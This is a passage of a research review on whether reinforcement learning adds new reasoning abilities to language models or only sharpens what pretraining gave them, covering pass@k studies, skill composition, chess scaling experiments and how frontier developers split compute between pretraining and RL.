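*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean(*r*)) / std(*r*),

where *r* is the reward, 1 or 0, and the mean and standard deviation cover all the attempts at the same problem. Yue and colleagues used eight attempts. If one of the eight succeeds, it scores about +2.6 and each failure about −0.4, so training strongly reinforces the rare success. But a model that solves a problem 1 per cent of the time will fail all eight attempts more than nine times in ten. The problem then contributes nothing, while updates from easier problems keep changing the weights. Raising the number of attempts to 32 improved pass@k a little, as this account would predict, but the base model still finished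 ahead.

Two other checks pointed towards sharpening. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest, the base model solved 23 at least once and the RL-trained model solved 19, all of them among the 23. On part of a coding benchmark, the RL-trained model solved one problem that its starting model had missed, but missed four that the starting model had solved. The researchers also found that the RL-trained model's solutions were among the base model's more probable outputs, but they checked this on only two problems, so the result is suggestive at best.

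RL also makes a model's answers more alike, which by itself would reduce the benefit of repeated tries. Raising the RL-trained model's sampling temperature until its output was about as varied as the base model's removed only part of the difference.

Distillation trains a model to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions. A Qwen model trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1 clearly beat its base model at every value of *k* the researchers plotted, so imitation extended the range of problems the model could solve, which RL had not done. This result is hard to count as evidence for either side, because DeepSeek-R1 had itself acquired much of its skill through RL.

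Yue and colleagues provide the best-known evidence that RL adds little, but they limit their conclusion to current methods. They argue that pretraining makes RL possible in a space as large as language, but also keeps it near the solutions the base model already favours, because most outputs that stray from these are nonsense and earn no reward. They recommend better exploration and repeated interaction with an environment, citing Silver and Sutton's "era of experience".

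### Lucky guesses

A model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning, and this becomes more likely with more attempts. Answers on AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have about a 64 per cent chance of finding the right one at least once in 1,024 tries. The base model stands to gain more from this than the model trained with reinforcement learning, because its answers vary more.

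Yue and colleagues read solutions to check whether lucky guesses explained the crossing. In GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, they took the problems that each model had solved, but in fewer than 5 per cent of attempts. Each model had 25 such problems. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of them, and the RL-trained model for 23. On AIME, they first removed problems that a model could guess without working. Among the hardest that remained, the base model had a sound solution for five of six, after they set one ambiguous case aside, and the RL-trained model for four of six. Lucky guesses therefore do not seem to explain the crossing, though the AIME comparison rests on very few problems.

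It is also hard to judge whether a solution is sound. One of the two base-model solutions that they print as correct counts the residents who own all four of certain items. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924, when the sum is 2,024. It then writes 805 where its own figures give 905. The two errors cancel, and it reaches the right answer, 73. The method is reasonable, so the answer was not a blind guess, but a strict marker would fail the solution.

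Lucky guesses are less of a concern in code, since a program is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance, and the curves crossed there too. The best way to guard against lucky guesses is to check every step automatically, which requires problems built for the purpose.

### Changing the task and the size of the model

*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports the crossing on some tasks but not on others. The researchers assembled 92,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation and tables, each with an automatic or model-based check, and used them to train Qwen2.5 base models with 7 and 32 billion weights.

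On AIME, the smaller model's curves crossed at *k* = 64, much as Yue and colleagues had found, but the larger model's RL-trained version stayed ahead throughout. On zebra puzzles, in which the solver uses a list of clues to work out details such as who lives in which house, RL extended the range of puzzles each model could solve. The smaller model levelled off at about 32 attempts, while the larger one was still improving at the largest *k* tested.

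Cheng and colleagues attribute the contrast to what the models had seen in pretraining. Training on unrelated subjects improved mathematics, code and science, which suggests that RL was bringing out skills the models already had. Logic, simulation and tables improved mainly when the models trained on those tasks. Zebra puzzles are probably rare in pretraining data, so the models had more left to learn about them.

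Part of the puzzle gain may come from learning the required answer format. Other RL-trained models that had not practised these puzzles scored around 1 per cent or less, even with partial credit, which suggests that the grader often could not parse their answers. The results also depended on the sampling settings. A higher temperature, or a looser cut-off on unlikely tokens, improved pass@k at large *k*, and the researchers advise treating the measure as informative but not exhaustive.

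Nobody outside the developer knows the full contents of Qwen's pretraining data, so the explanation based on exposure is an inference. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) avoided this uncertainty by controlling all the training data. (Xiang Yue is not the Yang Yue who led the study above.) They pretrained small models, with 100 million weights, on 10 billion tokens of generated arithmetic word problems requiring 2 to 10 operations. They then trained the models with RL on problems from one of four difficulty ranges and measured pass@128 on three kinds of test.

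On problems with 2 to 10 operations, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128, whichever range of problems it trained on. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, just past what the base model had learned, raised pass@128 both on problems in that range and on those with 15 to 20 operations, where the base model almost always failed. The largest gain was 42 percentage points. The researchers call the 11-to-14 range the model's edge of competence. Training on problems that were too easy or far too hard did not produce such gains.

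A program checked each reasoning step as well as the final answer, so lucky guesses did not count. The result is therefore the cleanest evidence in the dispute that RL can extend the range of problems a model can solve. It also reconciles the earlier findings, because contest mathematics is already familiar to Qwen and leaves RL little to add at large *k*.

The success of RL still depended on pretraining. The researchers varied how much of the pretraining data consisted of simple problems in a second setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. With none, or with 0.1 per cent, RL failed to carry the model's skill over to the new setting. With 1 per cent it succeeded, even on problems of 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by up to 60 points. This closely fits the theory that pretraining provides the foundation for RL, although a very small model that knows only arithmetic may behave differently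 from a large one.

### From no successes to nearly all

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, looked for a task where the starting model fails every time. They adapted the logic of Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game about factories that sort robots by coloured patterns, into a new programming language. They also wrote new puzzles, which could not have appeared in pretraining data. The starting model, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights already trained to follow instructions, failed all 128 attempts at each of 100 test problems from one family of puzzles.

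RL with an all-or-nothing reward made no progress because no attempt earned the reward. The researchers therefore began with partial credit, rewarding the model for the fraction of tests its program passed. Partial scores improved but soon levelled off, with full solutions still below 1 per cent. The researchers then switched to the all-or-nothing reward. Almost nothing changed for about 450 steps, and then the success rate rose abruptly to nearly 100 per cent. The researchers call this grokking, a term for sudden generalisation after a long period of training with little improvement.

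Pass@128 cannot rule out sharpening, although calling this sharpening stretches the word. Zero successes in 12,800 attempts is compatible with an average success rate as high as about one in 4,000. Training made many more attempts than the test did. With 48 puzzles per step and 16 attempts at each, 450 steps amount to roughly 345,000 attempts. The test would probably have missed a solution that occurs once in 50,000 attempts, but training would produce it about seven times, which might be enough for RL to find and reinforce it.

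Each RL update only shifts probability among things the current model might already do, but many updates together can produce a model that reliably does something the original would never have done in practice. Suppose a solution needs ten unusual choices and the starting model makes each of them 1 per cent of the time. The whole solution then has a probability of 10^−20, too low to find with any feasible amount of sampling. With partial credit, RL can make the choices more likely a few at a time, without ever having to produce anything very unlikely under the current model. Shen and colleagues' chess experiments are consistent with this account, since RL promoted moves that the pretrained network almost never played.

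How well the new skill transferred depended on how the new problems differed from the trained ones. On another set of tasks, which required programs that simulate bouncing balls, Sun and colleagues found good transfer to harder versions and to new combinations of trained features, but poor transfer where the solution needed a different idea. *OMEGA* (2025), an earlier project on mathematics, similarly reports that RL gave strong gains on the practised problem types, but accuracy stayed near zero in most settings that called for a new strategy. There is still little evidence of discovery in the sense of inventing an approach.

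### Combining old skills

Much of the evidence for discovery concerns combinations of known skills. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught a model invented functions that transform strings of letters, then used RL to train it on combinations of them, such as *g*(*f*(*x*)). The model learned combinations that had not appeared in training, including chains of more than two functions. The ability to combine skills also carried over to a different task, provided the model already knew that task's basic steps. Next-token training on the same data produced none of these results.

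In that last comparison, both methods had the same material, but only learning from rewarded attempts produced a general skill. However, next-token training had supplied the functions to be combined, and Yuan and colleagues recommend building basic skills into the base model before using RL to develop advanced ones. In a blog post about the work, they add that the negative pass@k results hold only on tasks where the base model already does well.

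RL on the separate functions alone did not teach the model to combine them. *OMEGA* reports the same failure in mathematics, where models that had mastered two skills separately usually could not solve problems that needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improves the single skills, but training on single skills may not be enough for combined tasks.

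Researchers disagree about whether RL can teach a model to combine skills it has never combined before. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model learned to evaluate and invert functions in a small number system, then practised problems that chained three to five such steps together. RL extended the skill to these longer chains if earlier training had included some two-part chains, but brought no improvement otherwise, even though the model knew each step. The paper notes that this conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' findings. The two results may be compatible if RL needs problems at the edge of a model's competence. Yuan and colleagues' RL could begin with simple combinations, whereas a model that has never combined anything may earn no reward on chains of three to five parts.

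Larger models benefit from such practice too. *Composition-RL* (2026) compares RL on ordinary problems with RL on pairs in which the second problem depends on the answer to the first. On chains of three problems, a model with 4 billion weights averaged 69 per cent accuracy after training on pairs and 40 per cent after ordinary RL. A model with 30 billion weights averaged 78 per cent and 58 per cent respectively. These are averages per attempt, so they show that the skill became more reliable, but not that the models lacked it before.

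*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) used the number game Countdown to examine more closely what a model learns to combine. Players must use arithmetic to reach a target from a given set of numbers, and each solution has a shape, determined by which partial results feed into which. The study found that RL carried over to larger sets of numbers and to shapes absent from training. The model mastered solutions that split the work evenly before those with one long chain, and it stayed weak on some chains of the same depth. Its failures therefore depended on structure as well as length, which a single pass@k figure would not show.

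### Agents that look things up

All the tests so far give the model one uninterrupted try at a time. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) studied a model that can search for information between steps. Their measure, PASS@(*k*,*T*), is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds when each attempt may use up to *T* rounds of search. *T* matters for a question such as "What is the nationality of the director of film X?" The agent must find the director's name before it can search for the nationality, so repeating a single search does not help.

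The researchers trained a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights on 200 questions, then gave it 64 attempts at each test problem and up to five rounds of search. On 100 questions that needed two dependent searches, the starting model was slightly ahead at one attempt, by 36.3 per cent to 33.5, but the RL-trained model was ahead at 64 attempts, by 81 per cent to 77. The RL-trained model therefore gained on the starting model with more attempts, the reverse of the pattern in mathematics. The researchers conclude that RL expanded what the agent could do.

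That conclusion rests on five problems gained and one lost. If each of the six were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22 per cent of the time. A control test on 100 mathematics problems, for which the model had no search tool and no RL practice, also gives an idea of how much results vary by chance: the model gained three problems and lost three. Zhai and colleagues say the starting model could not solve the newly solved questions in any number of attempts, but they tried 64, and a model that solves a problem 1 per cent of the time will fail all 64 attempts more often than not. They explain the gains by saying that RL reweights strategies the starting model already had.

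The comparison with imitation is stronger. The researchers trained another copy of the model to imitate worked search sequences for the same 200 questions. It solved 73 of the 100 two-step questions, fewer than the starting model. The RL-trained model solved nine that the imitator missed, and the imitator solved one that the RL-trained model missed. A split this uneven would occur by chance about 2 per cent of the time. Imitation also made the agent's searches less varied, with an average of about 15 different search sequences per question, compared with 45 after RL and 40 before any training. However, the researchers built the worked sequences from annotations in the dataset, and richer demonstrations by skilled searchers might have done better.

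### Why sharpening supports both views

If RL only sharpens abilities the base model already has, the result fits both views. People who think pretraining alone suffices would expect those abilities to be within reach of a model that learned by predicting text, and people who believe in a ceiling would expect the trained system to be confined to what a model built on human text can produce. Evidence that RL discovers new abilities is not much easier to interpret. Silver and Sutton could point to abilities that only practice produced, while Amodei and Patel could point out that RL depended on ingredients from earlier training and often failed without them. Abdulsalam (2026) combines both points in *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, where the base model supplies weak ingredients and RL builds them into reliable strategies.

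If reinforcement learning only sharpens a base model, so that it more reliably finds solutions it could already reach, this supports an imitation ceiling only if the base model's own range stops near expert level. The range may extend further, because a base model combines the work of many authors and, with hundreds of attempts, may reach solutions that none of them would have found. If it extends well beyond the best people, sharpening alone could produce a superhuman system.

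Researchers could test this with a series of base models that differ in how much pretraining they received. They would need problems that can be checked automatically and that range in difficulty to far beyond what the best people can solve. For each model, they would measure pass@k at a large, fixed *k* before and after RL. They would also need to allow the same reasoning length per attempt before and after RL, and give the base model as many attempts as RL used in training, so that they don't mistake a solution the base model rarely produces for a new one.

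If the range of problems base models can solve kept growing past expert level, and RL only made their solutions reliable, that would favour pretraining as the main source of ability. If that range flattened near expert level while further RL kept adding solutions to problems that no base model solved, that would support the practical ceiling. A third possibility, which the foundation version predicts, is that RL lets every base model solve new problems, but stronger base models gain more of them.

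None of the studies above is this test, because they used models of at most 32 billion weights on problems that experts can solve. Cheng and colleagues came closest. They trained two models, and the AIME curves crossed for the smaller model but not for the larger one. This result somewhat favors the foundation version, but it compares only two models on a contest of 30 problems.

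## Dividing a fixed compute budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning

Shen and colleagues built a series of chess models, small enough to train dozens of times, with different amounts of pretraining, and tested them before and after reinforcement learning (RL). They measured both stages in the same unit of compute, so they could also examine how a developer should split a fixed budget between imitating people and learning by trial and error.

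### Three stages of training

In the first stage, models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion weights, learned to predict the next token in chess games that people played on Lichess in 2022. Each move took four tokens, and the full dataset had 54 billion tokens. The players' ratings ranged from 800 to 3000.

The second stage used supervised fine-tuning, which is training on worked examples, to teach the models to consider several lines of play before choosing one. For each of about 33,000 puzzles, a pretrained model proposed up to eight first moves and several continuations after each. The researchers wrote these lines out one after another and added the line that Stockfish judged best. The models then learned to imitate the whole sequence, so their "reasoning" consisted entirely of chess moves.

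The third stage was RL on puzzles with a single correct solution. The model chose each move, and the program played the opponent's replies until the puzzle ended. The reward was 1 if every move was right and 0 otherwise. The model made eight attempts at each puzzle, and the GRPO algorithm reinforced the successful ones.

The researchers tested the models on 1,480 new puzzles in five bands of difficulty. The models rarely solved any in the hardest band, rated above 2400, so the researchers left that band out of the overall scores. The experiment therefore can't show whether progress levels off at expert level.

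### The best split

Pretraining a model with *N* weights on *T* tokens takes about 6*NT* arithmetic operations. RL takes about 10 operations per weight for each token: 2 to generate the text, 2 to run it through a reference copy of the model that keeps training from drifting too far, and 6 to update the weights. A token of RL therefore takes five thirds as much compute as a token of pretraining.

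Shen and colleagues took models with 20, 50, 200 and 680 million weights, stopped their pretraining at various points, and ran RL from each point for 1,000 to 5,000 steps. This gave 36 combinations. For each total compute budget, they looked for the combination with the highest pass@1.

For the 20-million-weight model, the best share of compute for RL rose from 5 per cent at small budgets to 32 per cent at large ones. At small budgets, starting RL earlier did not make up for the weaker pretrained model. At larger budgets, further pretraining added less, and RL became the better use of the extra compute.

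Part of this rise probably comes from holding the model's size fixed, since a small network can learn only so much from additional games. When the researchers used a fitted formula to increase the model's size with the budget, the best RL share rose more gently, from about 20 per cent at 50 million weights to about 28 per cent at 680 million. Somewhat higher or lower shares do almost as well, so the exact percentages matter less than the upward trend. Pretraining takes most of the compute throughout.

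The best split also depends on how many answers the developer can generate and check. RL hardly changed pass@16 in the larger models, sometimes lowering it slightly, and raised it substantially only in the smallest model. Spending the same compute on more pretraining often raised pass@16 more than RL did. A developer who can check many answers should therefore put more into pretraining than one who needs the first answer to be right.

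### A formula for both stages

Shen and colleagues summarize their results in one equation:

*R* = *f*(*L*_pt) + *g*(*N*,*T*) × (log₁₀ *C*_RL − log₁₀ *C*_ref).

- *R* is the predicted pass@1 after RL, on puzzles of intermediate difficulty.
- *L*_pt is the pretraining loss, the model's average penalty when it predicts human games it has not seen. Lower is better.
- *f* converts that loss into the expected score after a reference amount of RL, *C*_ref, which the researchers set at 10²⁰ operations.
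- *g* is the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute. It depends on the number of weights *N* and the number of pretraining tokens *T*.
- The bracket counts how many tenfold steps the actual RL compute, *C*_RL, lies above or below the reference.

The fitted version of *f* is roughly 0.031 + 129.85 × e^(−12.85 *L*_pt). Suppose a model has a loss of 0.50 and gains 0.05 for each tenfold increase in RL. The formula gives it a score of 0.24 after 10²⁰ operations of RL and 0.19 after 10¹⁹. If more pretraining lowers the loss to 0.48 and raises the gain to 0.055, the model scores 0.30 after 10²⁰ operations and about 0.25 after 10¹⁹. That 0.25 is slightly higher than the original model's score with ten times as much RL.

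Loss and later performance are very closely linked. The rank correlation between them was between 0.93 and 0.99 in size, where 1 would mean that ranking the models from lowest to highest loss gave the same order as ranking them from best to worst performance. It was highest at the largest amounts of RL, but those figures need some caution. A model with 20 million weights could not have used more than about 10¹⁹ operations in 5,000 steps, so its score at 10²⁰ comes from extending a fitted line. However, the correlation was already 0.93 at 10¹⁶ operations, where no extrapolation is needed.

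Models pretrained on more data also improved faster under RL. The correlation between the gain per tenfold increase and the logarithm of the token count was 0.84, and data mattered more than model size. This held on puzzles of intermediate difficulty. On easy puzzles, the strongest models had little room to improve because they solved nearly all of them.

When the researchers left out one run at a time and predicted it from the rest, the typical error was about 2 percentage points. It rose to about 5 points when they left out every run of the largest model. The second test is the better guide to the formula's accuracy at untested model sizes.

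### Where reinforcement learning levels off

A score can't rise by the same amount with every tenfold increase forever, because it can't pass 100 per cent. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, followed RL runs long enough to see them flatten. They used more than 400,000 hours of processor time, mostly on mathematics problems with checkable answers, and found that the results fit an S-shaped curve:

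*R*_C − *R*₀ = (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*_mid/*C*)^*B*).

Here *R*₀ is the score at which the fitted curve starts, *A* is the level at which it flattens, *C*_mid is the compute needed to reach half the total gain, and *B* sets how steep the curve is. In the standard run, on a model with 8 billion weights, *C*_mid was about 2,500 processor-hours and *B* was 1.92. Doubling the compute from *C*_mid takes the model from 50 per cent of its total gain to 79 per cent, and the next two doublings take it to 93 and then 98 per cent.

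The middle of such a curve looks like a straight line when compute is on a logarithmic scale, so Amodei's claim that RL performance rises linearly with the logarithm of training time fairly describes part of a run. For one model trained on one set of problems, the claim stops being true near the top of the curve. But he was speaking of a wide variety of tasks, and new tasks or a stronger base model could allow performance to rise again.

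The flattening level *A* also depends on the training recipe. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61, far more than the margin of error of about 0.02. Larger batches and longer reasoning raised it too. Some methods that led early on flattened at a lower level, so choosing a method from short runs can lead to the wrong choice. In the final combined recipe, though, removing any single improvement made little difference to *A* and mostly affected how fast the model approached it.

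A plateau in one RL run is weak evidence about what RL can do. It may result from a poor recipe or from reusing the same problems. Khatri and colleagues added compute by training the model repeatedly on the same 52,000 or so problems, which differs from the continuing stream of experience that Silver and Sutton describe.

The level at which performance flattens during RL also depends on the base model. Under the same recipe, the much larger Llama-4 Scout flattened at 0.71, compared with 0.61 for the smaller model. It surpassed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute. In chess, Shen and colleagues could estimate the flattening level only for their 20-million-weight models, because larger ones would have needed much longer runs. Across ten runs of the 20-million-weight models, the level ranged from 0.12 to 0.47 and was generally higher for models with lower pretraining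 loss.

Better-pretrained models may improve faster largely because they have a higher ceiling. If two S-curves start from the same score and flatten after the same number of tenfold increases in compute, the one that ends higher must be steeper in the middle.

In the chess formula, the gains from RL continue in a straight line, while the pretraining loss has a floor of about 0.41 because nobody can predict human moves perfectly. This biases the formula towards RL, which it is bound to favour at a large enough budget. The researchers kept their projection within the range of compute they had observed, where it closely matched the measured results.

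### Which moves became more likely

Chess has few enough legal moves that the researchers could compare the model's probability for every move before and after RL. They first tested whether RL acts like lowering the temperature, and found that it does so at most partly. For a model with 50 million weights, the best single temperature accounted for about 17 per cent of the change over 750 steps of RL. The effect varied widely between positions.

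On easy puzzles, RL mostly raised the probability of correct moves that were already likely. On hard puzzles, it more often raised a correct move from below 5 per cent probability into the model's top three. In one hard puzzle, the pretrained model put about 95 per cent of its probability on a wrong move and almost none on the right one. Fine-tuning spread the probability over many moves, and RL then made the right one the most likely.

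A model that plays a move 5 per cent of the time has a 56 per cent chance of playing it at least once in sixteen attempts. But many puzzles need several correct moves in a row. If three moves each have a 5 per cent chance, the model will play all three only about once in 8,000 attempts, so making those moves more likely can still let it solve puzzles it almost never solved before.

RL also made some wrong moves more likely, again more so on hard puzzles. A wrong move never earns a reward on its own puzzle, so the model probably learned it from other puzzles where similar moves worked. Shen and colleagues think pass@16 barely changed because RL helped the model solve some new puzzles but made it more likely to settle on the wrong answer to others.

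The flat pass@16 in chess may be partly due to fine-tuning the model before RL, and not only to RL itself. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) compared RL with and without fine-tuning first, using a language model with 1 billion weights and school-level word problems. Pass@32 fell slightly when RL followed fine-tuning, but rose along with pass@1 when they applied RL directly to the pretrained model. They suggest that a model already trained on correct solutions to the same questions explores less. Fine-tuning can't be the whole explanation, since Yue and colleagues mostly applied RL directly to base models and still saw the base models catch up with the RL-trained ones at large *k*.

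### Tests on mathematical text

Shen and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with a language model of about 1 billion weights. They pretrained it mainly on mathematical text, saved 14 versions between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens, and gave each one fine-tuning and RL on mathematics problems. Versions with lower pretraining loss again did better after RL, and those with more pretraining again improved faster. This gives the formula some support, but all 14 versions came from a single pretraining run, so model size didn't vary and loss fell as the token count rose. The experiment therefore can't separate the effects of loss and token count. Shen and colleagues also didn't look for the best split of compute between pretraining and RL.

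Bansal and colleagues tested how early RL can begin. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, RL raised their model's pass@1 on word problems from about 2 to 18 per cent, although some runs that began this early did not improve. By 10 billion tokens, RL alone matched fine-tuning followed by RL. Harder, competition-style problems needed more preparation. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematical and reasoning text to the pretraining data substantially increased the gain from RL, while making the model four times larger did not. The gain from RL therefore seems to depend more on the content of the pretraining data than on the size of the model, which agrees with the chess results.

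The best split also depends on how far the target problems are from the training data. Zhang and colleagues divided a fixed budget between RL and further next-token training, both on generated arithmetic problems with 11 to 14 operations. Giving RL 20 per cent of the budget produced the best pass@1 within that range. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, giving it 80 per cent worked better, though RL still worked best after some next-token training.

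How developers spend the RL compute matters too. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) reports that the best number of attempts per problem rises with the budget before levelling off. Shen and colleagues used eight attempts throughout, so they may have underestimated what RL could do with the largest budgets.

### Why both stages can matter more

RL deserves a growing share of the budget even though its results depend heavily on pretraining, because the best split depends on how much additional compute would improve the model in each stage. At that split, an extra unit of compute produces the same improvement in either stage, since otherwise the developer could do better by moving some compute across. Each stage should therefore receive compute in proportion to the improvement from a 1 per cent increase in its own compute.

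Suppose a 1 per cent increase in pretraining compute adds four times as much to the score as a 1 per cent increase in RL compute. Pretraining should then get four times the compute, a split of 80 to 20. If the ratio falls to two at a larger budget, the split becomes 67 to 33. RL's share grows even though a 1 per cent increase in pretraining compute still adds twice as much to the score. Ignoring fine-tuning compute, the rise in RL's share from 5 to 32 per cent in the smallest chess model corresponds to a ratio that falls from 19 to about 2.

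Returns to human data fell faster than returns to practice, even though the models had not run out of human games. This trend supports Silver and Sutton, since it is what one would expect from a practical ceiling. If good text becomes scarce, the shift towards RL should be stronger. The results also support defenders of pretraining, because RL achieved more on a stronger base at every stage of the comparison, as the foundation version predicts. Each camp also accepts most of the other's evidence here, so the chess results barely change the odds between the weak versions.

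These results do count against two stronger positions. RL became a better use of extra compute at larger budgets, which should not have happened if pretraining alone were enough. And in the ten runs long enough to show where the gains from RL level off, the better-pretrained models generally finished higher. If human data locks a system into inferior habits, as Sutton argues, the models with the most human data should at some point have fallen behind as RL continued.

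Sutton could reply that all those models began with human games. Shen and colleagues had no group that learned from experience alone, because an untrained model would almost never earn a reward. That is a good reason in language but a weaker one in chess, which AlphaZero learned from self-play alone. A self-play group with the same budget would have allowed a direct comparison between human data and experience, which is what the practical ceiling claim is about. The models were also small and practised only on puzzles with one right answer, so the best RL share could be quite different for a large language model or for work that nobody can check automatically.

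## Where the gains of frontier models came from, 2024 to 2026

Shen and colleagues could vary pretraining and reinforcement learning (RL) separately because their chess models were small. Only the companies that build frontier models, the most capable language models at a given time, could run the same experiment at full scale, and they publish little about how they divide compute between the two stages. Outsiders have to rely on scattered disclosures, charts without numbers, and occasional releases in which only one stage seems to have changed.

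### Shares of compute and shares of gains

A training stage's share of the compute is a poor guide to its share of the improvement. For example, RL might use 4 per cent of the compute and account for most of a gain in mathematics, but that gain would not have been possible without the pretraining that used the other 96 per cent.

Even complete records might not settle how to divide the credit. Suppose a company improves both pretraining and RL between one model and the next. A model with neither improvement scores 20, a model with either one scores 30, and a model with both scores 60, so the total gain is 40 points. Pretraining's share of that gain depends only on the order in which we count the improvements. If we count pretraining first, it raises the score from 20 to 30 and accounts for 10 points, a quarter of the gain. If we count it last, it raises the score from 30 to 60 and accounts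 for 30 points, three quarters of the gain.

The ambiguity comes from the points that appear only when both improvements are present:

60 − 30 − 30 + 20 = 20.

Averaging over the two orders gives each stage 20 of the 40 points, an average that game theorists call the Shapley value. By convention, this method splits the points that the stages produce jointly into equal shares. If the stages did not interact, the model with both improvements would score 40 and the order would not matter.

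Pretraining and RL do interact, at least in the cases researchers have measured. Shen and colleagues' better-pretrained chess models gained more from RL, and Rush reports in *A technical report on Composer 2* that lowering a commercial coding model's pretraining loss improved its performance after RL. A claim that most recent progress came from RL is therefore incomplete until we know what comparison it is based on. One good comparison is with the score the new model would have had with the old pretraining, which is one of the two 30s in the example, but developers rarely publish that score.

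### What companies have disclosed about compute

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained its reasoning model R1-Zero with reinforcement learning and reported the processor time. According to Khatri and colleagues, the reinforcement learning took 100,000 processor-hours, or 3.75 per cent of the compute used for pretraining.

Elon Musk's xAI scaled up RL much further with Grok 4 in July 2025. The company said it had used ten times as much compute for RL as it had for Grok 3, according to Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*. A chart in the launch video showed RL using about as much compute as pretraining, according to the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025). xAI published no model card with the details. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* reports that training took more than ten times the processing power of the previous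 version, but that figure probably refers to RL alone. If pretraining compute stayed the same and RL compute rose from a tenth of that amount to match it, total compute would have less than doubled, from 1.1 to 2 times the pretraining compute.

The clearest disclosure of RL overtaking pretraining in compute comes from Cursor, a smaller developer that makes a code editor and trains its own coding models. *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) reports that Cursor scaled RL twentyfold on the same pretrained model, and that post-training (everything after pretraining) used more compute than pretraining had. *Introducing Composer 2.5* attributes 85 per cent of compute to "additional training and RL". That figure includes training other than RL, which for the preceding model included more next-token prediction on code.

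For some other companies there are only outside estimates, such as those by the industry analysts Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*. (This is Dylan Patel, not the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel.)

| Model | RL or post-training compute | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | RL at 3.75% of pretraining | Disclosed |
| Alibaba's Qwen models, early 2026 | Post-training at about 5% of pretraining | Estimate by Kourabi and Patel |
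| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at launch | Post-training probably under 5% of pretraining | Estimate by Kourabi and Patel |
| OpenAI's o3 | Over ten times the RL of o1, but less than pretraining | Increase disclosed; comparison with pretraining widely believed |
| Grok 4 | Ten times the RL of Grok 3, about equal to pretraining | Increase disclosed; comparison read off a chart |
| Composer 1.5 | Post-training above pretraining | Disclosed |
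| Composer 2.5 | 85% of the total, with RL and other added training combined | Disclosed |

These percentages depend on whether compute is measured in arithmetic operations or processor-hours. RL spends much of its time generating text, which uses processors less efficiently than pretraining does. If RL runs at half the speed of pretraining and both stages use the same number of operations, RL takes two thirds of the processor-hours.

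The percentages also leave out most of a company's research spending. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that the final runs behind released models took 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024. The figures for two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, were 22.6 and 12.3 per cent over roughly the following year. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Outsiders cannot tell how much of that work served pretraining and how much served RL.

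### Longer reasoning

RL also changes how a model uses compute after training. A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before it answers, and a longer chain usually gives a better answer. RL therefore both improves the model's results at a given length and lets it make use of much longer chains.

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord tried to separate the gains from RL and from longer reasoning in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model. He drew a line through its scores at different output lengths and measured how far the earlier model's score fell below that line at its own, shorter length. He attributed this gap to RL and the remaining gain, along the line, to longer reasoning.

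| Test | Gain at the same length (points) | Gain from longer reasoning (points) | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (contest problems) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (a practice contest) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

An earlier analysis by two Epoch AI researchers credited each source with about half of the gain. To estimate the gain from training, they compared the earlier model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet when its reasoning mode was off. But the newer model still wrote answers about twice as long, so some of the gain they credited to training came from longer answers.

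Anthropic has not said which model Claude 3.7 Sonnet started from. Ord assumes it was the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024, and argues that if Anthropic started from a better model, RL's share of the gain would be even smaller. That is true, but the October model had already gone through post-training, perhaps including some RL, so a comparison with the raw base model could give RL a larger share.

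The split between RL and longer reasoning also depends on which is credited first. Ord first credits RL with the gain at the short length, then credits longer reasoning with the rest. The opposite order would start by letting the earlier model write up to thirty times as much. The earlier model might have gained little from this, since Ord says that RL taught the model to use chains of that length. If it had gained 5 points on MATH, for example, RL would be credited with the other 29 of the 34.

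Ord's order suits his purpose of finding out what users will have to pay for, since longer reasoning adds to the price of every answer. The reverse order is more useful for the dispute about imitation, which is about what the model could not do without RL. The model appears to need RL to use a long chain of thought productively. Ord's figures show that better answers became more expensive to produce, but not that RL contributed little.

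### The million-fold estimate

Ord also calculates how much more RL it would take to keep improving. He begins with two charts of scores on the AIME mathematics contest, which OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. He judges that each chart covers about a hundredfold increase in compute. A hundredfold increase in the length of reasoning raised the score from about 20 to 80 per cent, while the same increase in RL raised it only from about 33 to 66. At that rate, going from 20 to 80 would take a 10,000-fold increase in RL. A later chart for o3 fits this estimate, with a rise from about 26 to 88 per cent over a 10,000-fold increase.

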